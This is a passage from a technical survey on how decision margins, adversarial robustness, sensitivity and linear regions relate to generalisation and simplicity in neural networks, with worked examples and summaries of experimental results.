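The competition's score ignores the direction of the relationship. A measure that orders 80% of pairs correctly in every group scores about 28%, and so does one that orders 20% correctly, because a reliably wrong order is just as informative. Their Kendall correlations are 0.6 and −0.6, so Mouton and colleagues use Kendall correlations to compare kinds of margin and the competition's score to compare their method with other entries.

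### Constrained margins

Mouton and colleagues suspected that the nearest boundary usually lies in a direction that has little to do with the classification task. Their constrained margin considers only changes along a few principal components of the training data. The first principal component is the direction in which the training images vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. If p₁ to pₘ are the first m components, each of length 1, the changed image must have the form

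x + β₁p₁ + β₂p₂ + … + βₘpₘ.

The constrained margin is the length of the smallest such change that reaches the boundary. It can never be shorter than the input margin, because it is a minimum over fewer changes. The one-step version for predicted class i and rival class j is

(zᵢ − zⱼ)/‖P(∇zᵢ − ∇zⱼ)‖,

where the rows of P are the m components. For the linear example 3x + 4y − 5 at (3, 1), the input margin is 1.6. If the training data vary mainly along x and m = 1, only the slope of 3 along x counts, so the constrained margin is 8/3, or about 2.67.

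For the main results, Mouton and colleagues used their modified DeepFool with a learning rate of 0.25, restricting every step to the allowed directions. They chose the number of components, m, by finding the bend in a plot of the variation each component explains. This gave between three and eight components, although a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. The table gives the Kendall correlations between the networks' average margins and their test accuracy (there was no Task 3).

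| Task | Dataset | Input margin | Hidden margin, first layer | Constrained margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 2 | SVHN | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 4 | CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 5 | CINIC-10, without batch normalisation | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 6 | Oxford Flowers | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 7 | Oxford Pets | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 8 | Fashion-MNIST | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.60 |
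| 9 | CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Average | | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

On average, input margins ordered 62% of pairs correctly, hidden margins 75% and constrained margins 83%. Part of the difference comes from the estimation method, because the input and hidden margins were estimated in one step and the constrained margins by an iterative search. With one-step estimates, constrained margins averaged 0.58, still far above input margins but only slightly above hidden margins. The iterative search probably helps because the boundary is farther away along the allowed directions, where the one-step estimate is less reliable.

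The comparison also favours hidden margins because Mouton and colleagues used the hidden layer that did best on these tasks, which was the first. The last layer averaged 0.35 and the mean over all layers 0.42. Nobody knows how to choose the right layer in advance.

On the four final tasks, constrained margins averaged 27.0% on the competition's score. The winning entry, which Natekar and Sharma (2020) describe in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, averaged 22.9%. It combined a measure of how well the hidden layers separate the classes with accuracy on blended training images.

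### Directions of lower variance

Searching in only a few dimensions might help regardless of which directions they are. To check this, Mouton and colleagues searched ten consecutive principal components at a time, from the first ten down to those that explain very little variation. In Task 1, the correlation between margin and test accuracy fell as the components explained less variation, and eventually became negative. In Task 4, the average distance to the boundary shrank rapidly after the first few sets, so the boundary was closer in directions of lower variance.

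In the thesis, Mouton added two comparisons on Tasks 1 and 6. Margins measured along ten randomly chosen components predicted generalisation much less well than margins along the top ten. As Mouton widened the search beyond the top ten to include more components, the correlation with generalisation fell until it matched that of ordinary input margins. These results show that the choice of directions matters, at least in these tasks, which Mouton had chosen because constrained margins had a large advantage there. Beyond component 1,000, the results are hard to interpret because Mouton often had difficulty finding a boundary within the valid pixel range.

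### Where constrained margins fail

Constrained margins did worst in Task 5, where they scored 5.1% on the competition's measure, while the six methods they were compared with all scored at least 15.9%. Task 5 is identical to Task 4 except that its networks have no batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Input and hidden margins also predicted less well in Task 5 than in Task 4, so the problem is not confined to the choice of directions. Using 270 components instead of five raised the correlation for constrained margins to about 0.40, but Mouton could not explain why.

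Comparing the margins of a shallow and a deep network can be misleading. In Task 1, constrained margin was clearly related to test accuracy among networks with two convolutional layers and among networks with six, but the relationship differed between the two groups. The margins still rank the networks well within each group.

Mouton also constructed a case in which margins measured along high-variance directions are misleading. Suppose the first feature is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and all the other features are random noise with a standard deviation of 10. A classifier that uses only the first feature is always right and has an input margin of 1. But the top principal component points along the noise, almost parallel to the boundary, so the constrained margin is very large and doesn't reflect how well the classes are separated. Principal components are computed without the labels,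 so they work on natural images only to the extent that the directions of greatest variation also help to distinguish the classes.

### Boundaries away from the data

A small input margin can be harmless. Suppose images have two features, x, which typically varies by about 1 between images, and y, which varies by about 0.001. Classifier A computes x, classifier B computes x + 20y, and each predicts class 1 if its result is positive. At (2, 0), both have an output margin of 2, but the input margin is 2 for A and only 2/√401, or about 0.1, for B. Natural variation in y changes B's result by only about 0.02, so the two classifiers agree on nearly all real images. Their constrained margins along x are both 2.

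Mouton found a similar pattern in real networks by splitting the change that reaches the nearest boundary into the principal components of the images. In 12 networks from four tasks, the top components, which together explain 70% of the variation between images, contributed about 1% of the change or less. The components that explain the last 1% of the variation contributed between 40% and 80%. This is partly because there are few top components and very many bottom ones. But the components in between contributed more per component than the top ones, which the number of components doesn't explain. The generalisation intervals in *Neural Expansion* also suggested that images differ mostly in directions to which the network is less sensitive.

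Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, studied this question using the data manifold, the low-dimensional surface of realistic images within the space of all possible pixel values. Researchers can only approximate this manifold for real datasets, so Stutz and colleagues also generated letters from 1,000 fonts using known shifts, rotations and other transformations, which let them compute the manifold exactly. When they altered a letter to cause an error and then looked for the nearest realistic letter, they almost always got the original back, because the alteration had left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

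They then searched for errors on the manifold by changing the font letters' transformations, or the inner code of an image generator for real datasets. These changes produced visible differences, such as an 8 without its tail. Finally, they trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and compared two kinds of robustness with test error:

- **Changes on the manifold:** attacks succeeded less often as test error fell. The relationship was strongest for the fonts and for EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, and weaker for Fashion-MNIST.
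- **Unrestricted changes:** the success rate of attacks hardly depended on test error, except in networks with adversarial training.

The first result is nearly true by definition, because a misclassified realistic image is an ordinary test error, so a network with fewer test errors should have fewer errors for the attack to find. The second result is more informative because it shows that a network can generalise better without its nearest boundaries moving much. This helps explain why input margins rank the PGDL networks so poorly.

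Constrained margins only roughly approximate distance along the manifold. The changed images from Mouton's search often had blacked-out sections or altered colours, so they did not look like realistic photographs. But unlike ordinary boundary points, they were visibly different from the originals.

### Does adversarial training cost accuracy?

Adversarial training pushes the nearest boundaries away from images and usually lowers ordinary accuracy, which suggests that those boundaries are relevant to real images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises two well-known explanations for the lower accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness can conflict for some data distributions, and Ilyas and colleagues attributed the conflict to features that help predict the class but are easy to change.

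For example, suppose each input has two features, x and y. The value of y is 0.05 for every input of one class and −0.05 for every input of the other, while x is 1 or −1 and indicates the right class 90% of the time. A classifier that uses only y is always right, but its input margin is 0.05. A classifier whose predictions stay the same when the input changes by 0.1 cannot use y, so it must rely on x and is right only 90% of the time.

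Stutz and colleagues object that such arguments allow perturbations that change the true class. In the example, changing y from 0.05 to −0.05 produces an input that occurs only in the other class. They also question Su and colleagues' comparison of ImageNet classifiers, because the classifiers differed in architecture and training method as well as accuracy. In their own experiments, adversarial training matched the accuracy of ordinary training when it had roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data. They conclude that robustness and accuracy are compatible, but that achieving both takes more data.

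*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is the most extensive measurement of this drawback so far. It compares 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The last column includes only networks for which Bunzel had a figure for the same architecture.

| Dataset and size of change | Networks | Mean accuracy on unaltered images | Mean difference from ordinary network | Same architecture only |
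|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −3.5 points | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −8.5 | −8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −17.5 | −14.0 |

Only two robust networks did better than their ordinary counterparts, by about 0.4 percentage points each. The figures for ordinary networks come from other publications, so training methods and datasets sometimes differ as well. The differences are still too consistent to dismiss, and they show that robust networks usually do worse in practice, though not that this is unavoidable.

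The loss of ordinary accuracy also depends on how much robustness the network is trained for. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains networks on unaltered images and on images with adversarial changes of several sizes. One ResNet-18 reached 92.8% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, close to the 93.0% that Bunzel gives for an ordinary ResNet-18, and 44.9% under changes of 8/255. Giving unaltered images more weight had improved both figures for this network, but for a larger one it raised ordinary accuracy and lowered accuracy at 8/255. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* that simplified image transformers can generalise well under attack if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the changes are moderate.

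The accuracy cost complicates Mouton and colleagues' explanation of their results, since directions of low variance may still help with classification. As Mouton notes, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on adversarially altered images, each labelled with the wrong class that the alteration had produced, and it still classified ordinary test images with some success. The altered features must therefore carry real information about the classes. Constrained margins may predict generalisation well because they leave out directions in which networks differ for reasons unrelated to accuracy, even if some of those directions help with classification.

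### Local simplicity depends on direction

An input margin describes a ball around the image, while a constrained margin describes only a three- to eight-dimensional slice through it. Mouton and colleagues point out that restricting the directions amounts to choosing a new measure of distance. Classifiers A and B above are equally simple by the constrained measure, but B is much less simple by the ordinary one.

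Networks with larger constrained margins, meaning that their predictions stay constant farther along the main directions of the data, usually generalise better. The ordinary input margin, which is the distance to the nearest change of prediction in any direction, is a weak predictor of generalisation. This result concerns averages over thousands of images, so it doesn't show that a large constrained margin at one image makes that image easier to classify. Baldock and colleagues used ordinary input margins, and nobody seems to have tested whether images with low prediction depth also have large constrained margins.

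### Language models

No comparison like PGDL exists for input margins in language models, partly because the models' decision boundaries are hard to compute. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) treats each generated token as a classification over the whole vocabulary and defines a decision boundary for complete answers. It concludes that computing this boundary directly is infeasible because the vocabulary is large and each token depends on the ones before it.

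Researchers have instead measured margins in the model's inner activations. Using Wikipedia text, *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far the activations lie inside the region for the predicted token. The median margin grew with model size, but the 5th percentile stayed between about 0.04 and 0.06, which the paper attributes to text that is ambiguous for any model. A comparison based on the smallest margins would therefore miss the difference between small and large models.

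Restricting the direction has a counterpart for text. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) takes a text classifier's output margin, subtracts the largest reduction that a small, approximately meaning-preserving change could cause, and uses the adjusted margin in generalisation bounds. As with constrained margins, the result depends on how well the allowed changes match the variation in real data.

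Choosing a layer is also a problem in language models. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests several complexity measures based on activations and gradients, none of them margins, as predictors of how well training checkpoints generalise. A few reached correlations above 0.5, but the same measure could have a strong positive correlation at one layer and a strong negative one at another. Some checkpoints that generalised well scored as simple and others as complex.

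## Mathematical examples that compare margin with simplicity

For strings of bits and small artificial datasets, researchers can define margin and simplicity exactly and sometimes prove whether a large margin goes with simplicity. Experiments on images leave this link uncertain because nobody can measure how complex an image classifier is in every sense.

### Random networks on bit strings

*Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2018) studies untrained ReLU networks with random weights. The input is a string of n bits, written as 1s and −1s. The network has a single output φ(x) whose sign gives the class, so |φ(x)| serves as the output margin. The paper measures simplicity by an input margin, the smallest number of bits one must flip to change the class.

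They prove that in very wide networks with Gaussian weights, the nearest differently classified string is about

h(x) = |φ(x)|/(2√(QF′)) · √(n/ln n)

flips away when n is large. Q is the average of φ(x)² over random networks, and F′ describes how fast the outputs for two strings become unrelated as the strings move apart. For ReLU networks F′ is at most 1, which makes the average distance at least √(n/(2π ln n)). That is about 1.9 flips for 100 bits and 13 flips for 10,000 bits. If one instead picks a function at random from all functions on n bits, a single flip is almost always enough.

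The proof compares two quantities that change quickly with the distance h:

1. In a very wide network, the outputs for two strings are jointly Gaussian. If the strings are h flips apart, their correlation is about 1 − 2F′h/n.
2. Suppose φ(x) = z√Q with z positive. The chance that a particular string h flips away has a negative output is then roughly e^(−nz²/(8F′h)).
3. When h is of the order of √n, up to logarithms, the number of strings at that distance is roughly e^((h/2) ln n).
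4. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of differently classified strings. It is tiny while h² is below nz²/(4F′ ln n) and enormous above it, and the square root of this threshold is h(x).

The argument rules out much closer strings with high probability. It is less conclusive about the upper limit, because a few unusual networks could account for a large expected number of differently classified strings. Simulations support the upper limit. In random networks with two hidden layers, De Palma and colleagues repeatedly flipped the bit that moved the output most towards zero. The average distance was 0.405·√(n/ln n), close to the predicted 0.399·√(n/ln n). An exhaustive search on strings of 50 to 150 bits gave similar distances.

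The distance also grew in proportion to |φ(x)|, as the formula predicts, so in these random networks, ranking strings by output margin gives nearly the same order as ranking them by input margin. Random flips are much less effective than well-chosen ones at changing the class. De Palma and colleagues prove that the number of random flips needed grows in proportion to n, and in simulations it was about n/3.

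They then trained 400 networks to tell even from odd MNIST digits, using 784 black-or-white pixels. After training, random bit strings were still close to the theoretical distance of 4.3 pixel flips from the other class. Correctly classified test digits were 10.5 flips away on average, and misclassified ones were 2.3 flips away. The distance still grew linearly with the output, though the search gives only upper bounds on the distance.

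### Parity, majority and description length

Input margin does not measure description length, because functions with equally short definitions can have very different margins. The parity function returns whether the number of ones in a string is even, and flipping any single bit changes its answer. The majority function, which also takes only a few words to define, returns whether ones outnumber zeros. On 101 bits, the all-ones string needs 51 flips before the majority function's answer changes.

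The table compares four functions on 101-bit strings. The sensitivity of a function at a string is the number of single-bit flips that change the string's class, and the average sensitivity is taken over all strings.

| Function | Description | Average flips to the other class | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | A few words | 1 | 101 |
| First bit | A few words | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | A few words | 4.5 | 8.0 |
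| Random label for every string | About 2¹⁰¹ bits | 1 | 50.5 |

Parity and a table of random labels have the same distance, but parity has a short description and the table has a long one. The distance therefore measures sensitivity to the most damaging flips rather than description length. It also differs from average sensitivity. For the first-bit function, flipping the first bit always changes the class, but flipping bits in random order takes 51 flips on average to change it.

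De Palma and colleagues recognise that parity has a short description although random networks almost never compute it. They also assert, without proof, that every classifier with large distances to the class boundary has low Kolmogorov complexity, which is true only relative to an arbitrary function. Suppose 1,000 random strings of 1,000 bits each are labelled 0 or 1 by coin toss. The strings almost certainly all differ from one another in more than 400 places. If a function is 1 within 100 flips of any string labelled 1, and 0 everywhere else, then each of the 1,000 strings needs more than 100 flips to change class. But any program for the function has to encode about 500 random strings, which takes roughly half a million bits. That is far more than parity needs, though little compared with the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ bits for an arbitrary function.

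### Low sensitivity in transformers

Later work has used sensitivity to study transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared them with LSTMs, an older architecture that reads a sequence one item at a time. With random weights, transformers had lower average sensitivity than LSTMs. When trained on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels, both learned increasingly sensitive functions during training, but the transformers fitted all the labels with a less sensitive function. Vasudeva et al. (2025) report in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* that transformers are also less sensitive than convolutional networks on image and language tasks, and that lower sensitivity is associated with better robustness.

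*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces the preference for low-sensitivity functions to the transformer architecture. Without layer normalisation, changing one of n input bits alters the output at any other position by at most an amount of order 1/n. Layer normalisation divides activations by their spread, so it can amplify a small difference when the spread is close to zero, but tiny changes to the weights undo this amplification. Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer that is sensitive to a large share of its input bits must also be sensitive to small changes in its weights, which makes such a transformer hard to find by training.

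*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) gives a result closer to the input margin. It counts strings with zero sensitivity, meaning that at least two bits must be flipped to change the class. It proves that for almost every choice of weights, a sufficiently wide transformer has many such strings once the input is long enough. Parity and the first-bit function have none, so almost no transformer computes either at every length. Average sensitivity would not have ruled out the first-bit function, whose average is only 1. The theorem does not apply to moderate lengths, at which transformers in the paper's experiments learned the first-bit function and majority but failed on parity.

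The preference can be overcome. Hahn and Rofin found that it disappears when the transformer can output intermediate results. *Learning Moderately Input-Sensitive Functions* (2025) also lists step-by-step generation, normalisation and weight decay as ways to learn sensitive functions.

A bias towards low sensitivity can also be a disadvantage. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings in which some bits had flipped at random, then tested them on clean strings. The transformers usually failed to learn random functions of a few bits. Suppose the true label is 1 only when three particular bits are all 1, and each bit flips with probability 25%. Even when all three observed bits are 1, the chance that all three original bits were 1 is only 0.75³, or 42%, so the best guess from noisy data is always 0. Peters and colleagues argue that the noise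 favours functions less sensitive than the true one, and that transformers settle on these because of their bias towards low sensitivity.

### When the largest margin gives a straight boundary

*Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves that a large margin and simplicity coincide in trained two-layer networks under certain conditions. The networks have no constant terms and use leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a constant α between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. The training data must be linearly separable and must also be symmetric, which means that for every example x the set contains −x with the opposite label.

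Under these conditions, any network with the largest possible normalised output margin computes a linear function. To see why, start with any network f and replace it with

g(x) = (f(x) − f(−x))/2.

If f is a two-layer leaky ReLU network without bias terms, then g(x) = (f(x) − f(−x))/2 is linear, because a leaky ReLU unit's value at t minus its value at −t is (1 + α)t, where α is the unit's slope for negative inputs. A network with the same weight norm as f can compute g by using each unit of f twice with opposite signs and dividing all the weights by √2. If the data are symmetric, so that −x appears with the opposite label whenever x appears, the output margin of g at x is the average of f's margins at x and −x. The smallest margin of g is therefore at least as large as that of f. Lyu and colleagues also show that a network with the largest possible margin for its weight norm must be linear.

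They also prove that gradient flow converges to this function, the linear classifier with the largest margin, if the random starting weights are small enough. This happens with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)) for m hidden units, which is 99.9% for 11 units. While the weights are still tiny, each hidden unit turns towards or away from the average of the examples, each multiplied by its label. The network then behaves as if it had only two hidden units.

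This analysis of early training is necessary because Lyu and Li's earlier theorem guarantees only a KKT point. Lyu and colleagues give an example with ordinary ReLUs in which a KKT point has a bent boundary. Three points at (1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) belong to one class and their opposites to the other. These two networks both have an output margin of 1 at all six points:

| | Straight | Bent |
|---|---|---|
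| Function | ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | ½ReLU(x + y) + ½ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(−x) |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 4.83 |
| Normalised output margin | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Decision boundary | x = 0 | \|y\| = −3x |
| Smallest input margin | 1 | 0.63 |

The straight boundary is simpler and is better by both kinds of margin.

Without symmetry, the simplest boundary may not have the largest output margin. Lyu and colleagues prove that adding three points to any linearly separable dataset can make gradient flow converge to a straight boundary whose normalised output margin is not the largest possible. One added point lies far from the boundary, and the other two lie close to it, far out on either side.

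In a smaller example, a straight boundary has to pass closer to the data than a bent one does. Put two points of one class at (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), and one point of the other class at (−0.1, 0). No straight line that separates the two classes can stay more than 0.1 from all three points. The boundary 0.2x + |y| = 0.5, which has two straight pieces, is 0.51 from each of them. When Lyu and colleagues trained networks on data with a similar layout but unequal gaps, the networks learned a straight boundary.

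### When a robust classifier has to be more complex

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs tasks in which no simple classifier has large input margins. In the first task, "simple" means linear. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each of the n input coordinates independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49.

Suppose n = 100,000 and a classifier outputs the sign of the sum of the coordinates. When y is 1, the sum averages 2,000 with a standard deviation of about 316, so the classifier makes about one error in eight billion inputs. Adding independent random noise between −0.5 and 0.5 to each coordinate makes little difference, because the noise mostly cancels. But lowering every coordinate by just over 0.02 brings a typical sum below zero, so the input margin in the ℓ∞ norm is only about 0.02.

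A second classifier rounds every coordinate to the nearer of 1 and −1 before adding them up. It makes the same predictions on unaltered inputs, but the rounding removes any change smaller than 1 per coordinate. Its input margin is therefore 1, about fifty times that of the first classifier.

Linear classifiers can gain robustness only by giving up accuracy. A classifier that uses a single coordinate is right 51% of the time, even if an attacker can change every coordinate by 0.5. One that adds up three coordinates is right 51.5% of the time on unaltered inputs but only 13.3% of the time under attack, because the attacker can make it wrong unless all three coordinates agree with the label. Nakkiran proves such a trade-off for linear classifiers that give every coordinate a weight of 0 or 1. The trade-off comes from the restriction to linear classifiers, since the rounding classifier is both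 accurate and robust.

The rounding classifier also shows that a function can be simpler near the data but more complicated as a whole. Its sum is constant within a distance of 1 of any possible input, so it has no slope or curvature there, while the plain sum slopes everywhere. But over the whole input space, the plain sum is a single linear function, whereas the rounded sum has 2ⁿ flat pieces with jumps between them.

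The rounding classifier still has a short description, so Nakkiran adds a second task with a much larger gap. The input is a string z of n bits preceded by one extra coordinate with the value ε·g(z), and the label is g(z), where g is a function that takes exponential time to compute. Reading the extra coordinate gives the right answer, but a change of size ε can erase it, and then the only way to predict the label is to compute g(z). If g is a random function of 50 bits, a table of its values has about 10¹⁵ entries.

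Nakkiran acknowledges that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature and suggests using one that is merely hard for networks of a given size. The constructions prove that robustness can require complexity, but not that it does for photographs.

### Networks that rely on the simplest feature

Training may not find a more robust function even when the network can compute one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets to test this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. A classifier that uses only a "linear" coordinate needs one boundary, while one that uses only a "5-slab" coordinate needs four, because the two classes alternate over five intervals. They define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces that gives the best possible accuracy.

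One dataset has 50 coordinates, one linear and 49 of the 5-slab type, and any one of them is enough to classify every example. To find out which coordinates a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of some coordinates among the examples and scored how well the network still separated the classes, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The score fell to 0.5 when they shuffled the linear coordinate but stayed at 1 when they shuffled all the slab coordinates at once, which showed that the networks did not use the slab coordinates. The result was the same with 249 slab coordinates. Networks trained without the linear coordinate reached 100% accuracy, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

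A network that used all d coordinates would have had an input margin of order √d, because an attacker would need to change a fixed share of them. The trained networks' margins did not grow with d. The same small change to every input ruined their predictions, and 99.6% of that change's size was along the linear coordinate.

Results on images were similar. Each picture in another dataset had a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy by relying only on the digits, although one of them classified the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

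The preference for simple features can reduce even ordinary accuracy. When Shah and colleagues made the linear coordinate only 95% reliable, networks still relied on it and reached about 95% test accuracy, although the slab coordinates in the same data would have allowed 100%.

Adversarial training increased the margins somewhat because the networks learned to combine several simple features, but they still ignored all the complex ones and did not reach the largest possible margin. Shah and colleagues conjecture that their findings extend to natural data, where features are harder to separate and rank by simplicity.

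In these experiments the simplest boundary has a small margin, unlike in Lyu and colleagues' symmetric data, where it has a large one. The two-layer networks in the non-robustness theorems also have small margins, but they combine many directions instead of relying on one.

### Smooth functions with many parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more parameters than just fitting it. Suppose a function with p parameters fits n examples in d dimensions, with a mean squared error at least ε below the noise level σ². Its Lipschitz constant must then be at least of order

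(ε/σ)·√(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic factors. About n parameters can be enough to fit the examples, but keeping the slope bounded takes about nd.

The proof starts with one fixed function of Lipschitz constant L and random labels of 1 and −1. When the input dimension d is high, the function's values concentrate around their average, so it cannot be near 1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share. The chance that it fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). The chance that any of N such functions fits is at most N times this bound. A class with p parameters behaves roughly like e^p separate functions, ignoring logarithms, so a good fit is unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L².

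The theorem requires moderately sized parameters and inputs drawn from a distribution with this concentration property. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, prove a weaker bound of order √(n/p) for any bounded data. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) recovers the original bound for some distributions with heavier tails, under an extra condition on the class of functions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that Das and colleagues have extended such results to common classification losses.

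Bubeck and Sellke also describe a function that achieves the smooth fit. Let b be a smooth bump that equals 1 at distance 0 and falls to 0 at distance 1. If all the examples xᵢ are at least 1 apart, the function

f(x) = y₁b(‖x − x₁‖) + … + yₙb(‖x − xₙ‖)

has the right value at every example and only moderate slopes. Close to any one example, it is hardly more than a single bump. As a whole, it stores the position and label of every example, which takes n(d + 1) numbers. For 1,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, that is about a million. A function with far fewer parameters could fit the same labels, but only with steeper slopes.

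For MNIST, the rule nd gives between 10⁶ and 10⁷ parameters, based on a guess that the images have an effective dimension of 15 to 150. In earlier experiments by other researchers, accuracy under attack rose sharply at around 2 × 10⁵ parameters and kept improving up to about 3 × 10⁶. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative.

The theorem requires noise in the labels. Without it, the true function might be both smooth and simple, like the straight boundary in Lyu and colleagues' symmetric data. The theorem also concerns the steepest slope anywhere, which, as Hein and Andriushchenko argued, may lie between the classes instead of near the examples. But Bubeck and Sellke cite a 2019 theorem about predictions that stay constant around each example. It shows that if a class of functions can fit any labels on well-separated points in this way, its VC dimension must be of order nd.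 The VC dimension is the largest number of points to which the class can assign every possible combination of labels.

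## Linear regions and curvature around data points

In the constructed examples, large margins only sometimes go with simplicity. The most direct test for trained networks is to measure simplicity near data points without using a margin, then check whether it changes with the margins. Researchers have mainly measured how many linear regions a ReLU network has near a point and how fast its gradient changes there.

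### Measuring regions and curvature

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, count the ReLU units that switch on or off near an image:

1. They choose 25 random directions at right angles to each other and move a distance r both ways along each, which gives 50 points around the image.
2. They run the 50 points through the first layer and count the units whose input is positive at some points and negative at others.
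3. They pass the points on to the next layer and count again, until they reach the output.

Each counted unit adds a border between linear regions near the image. The count is exact for the first layer but approximate for later ones, because the layers distort the neighbourhood. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the distortion was low for r up to 0.014, and most experiments used r = 0.005.

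*Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) instead measures the radius of the largest ball that fits inside an image's linear region. The ball need not be centred on the image, so its radius can be much larger than the distance from the image to the region's nearest edge.

Curvature needs a different approach, because the logits of a ReLU network have no curvature inside a linear region. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, compare the gradient of the loss ℓ at two points a distance h apart:

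curvature along z ≈ ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖/h, where z is a direction of length 1.

Both kinds of measurement depend on the chosen distance. The function used earlier to compare distance estimates has slope −1 up to x = 1 and slope −10 after that. Measured from x = 0, it gives:

| Measure | Distance 0.5 | Distance 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU units that switch | 0 | 1 |
| Change in slope per unit of distance, moving right | 0 | 6 |

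The decision boundary near a single image can also look highly curved or almost flat depending on the directions of the slice, as Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) show in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*. In a slice along two random directions, the boundary is far from the image, so a count along 25 random directions out of 3,072 can easily miss the directions in which the boundary is closest.

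The curvature of the loss also depends on the output margin, even when the logits are linear. With two classes, it then equals the squared slope of the logit difference times p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. In the earlier example 3x + 4y − 5, the loss has a curvature of about 0.008 at (3, 1), where the output margin is 8, and 6.25 on the decision boundary.

### Similar accuracy with different regions

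Zhang and Wu trained fully connected MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, using plain training, batch normalisation or dropout at each of two learning rates. Test accuracy was between 97.5% and 98.3% in all six cases, but the linear regions were very different.

Zhang and Wu took 1,000 test images and, for each of the ten classes, searched the image's linear region for the point most likely to belong to that class. They counted how many classes the network predicted within the region, and used the distance to the farthest of the ten points as a rough measure of the region's size.

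| | Learning rate | Plain | Batch normalisation | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes per region | 0.001 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| Classes per region | 0.0001 | 8.77 | 2.62 | 1.05 |
| Distance to farthest point | 0.001 | 26.4 | 14.9 | 25.3 |
| Distance to farthest point | 0.0001 | 23.8 | 7.6 | 25.4 |

At the lower learning rate, the average region in the plain network contained almost nine of the ten classes, so several decision boundaries ran through it. A large linear region therefore doesn't guarantee a large input margin. Zhang and Wu did not measure input margins, so the table can't show which of the six networks had the largest.

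They also found that, on the path from a test image to the average image of another class, the region at the decision boundary was usually narrower than the region around the test image. At boundaries found by an adversarial attack, the regions were more like those around test images. The function may therefore bend most between the classes rather than where an attack crosses the boundary.

### Training for larger linear regions

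Croce and colleagues enlarged linear regions deliberately. During training they added a penalty for each image,

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D),

where d_B is the distance to the edge of the linear region and d_D is the one-step distance to the decision boundary, counted as negative if the network misclassifies the image. The penalty disappears once the distances exceed the targets γ_B and γ_D. In practice, they penalised several of the nearest edges and boundaries at once to speed up training.

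The table shows results for small convolutional networks and ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Attacks give the lower end of each range of error rates, and proofs give the upper end.

| Training | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, altered | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9% | 74–100% | 24.6% | 91–100% |
| Adversarial | 0.8% | 3–100% | 27.0% | 52.5–88.5% |
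| Penalty | 1.7% | 6.0% | 34.6% | 57.5–61.0% |
| Both | 1.2% | 3.6% | 35.4% | 47.9–54.2% |

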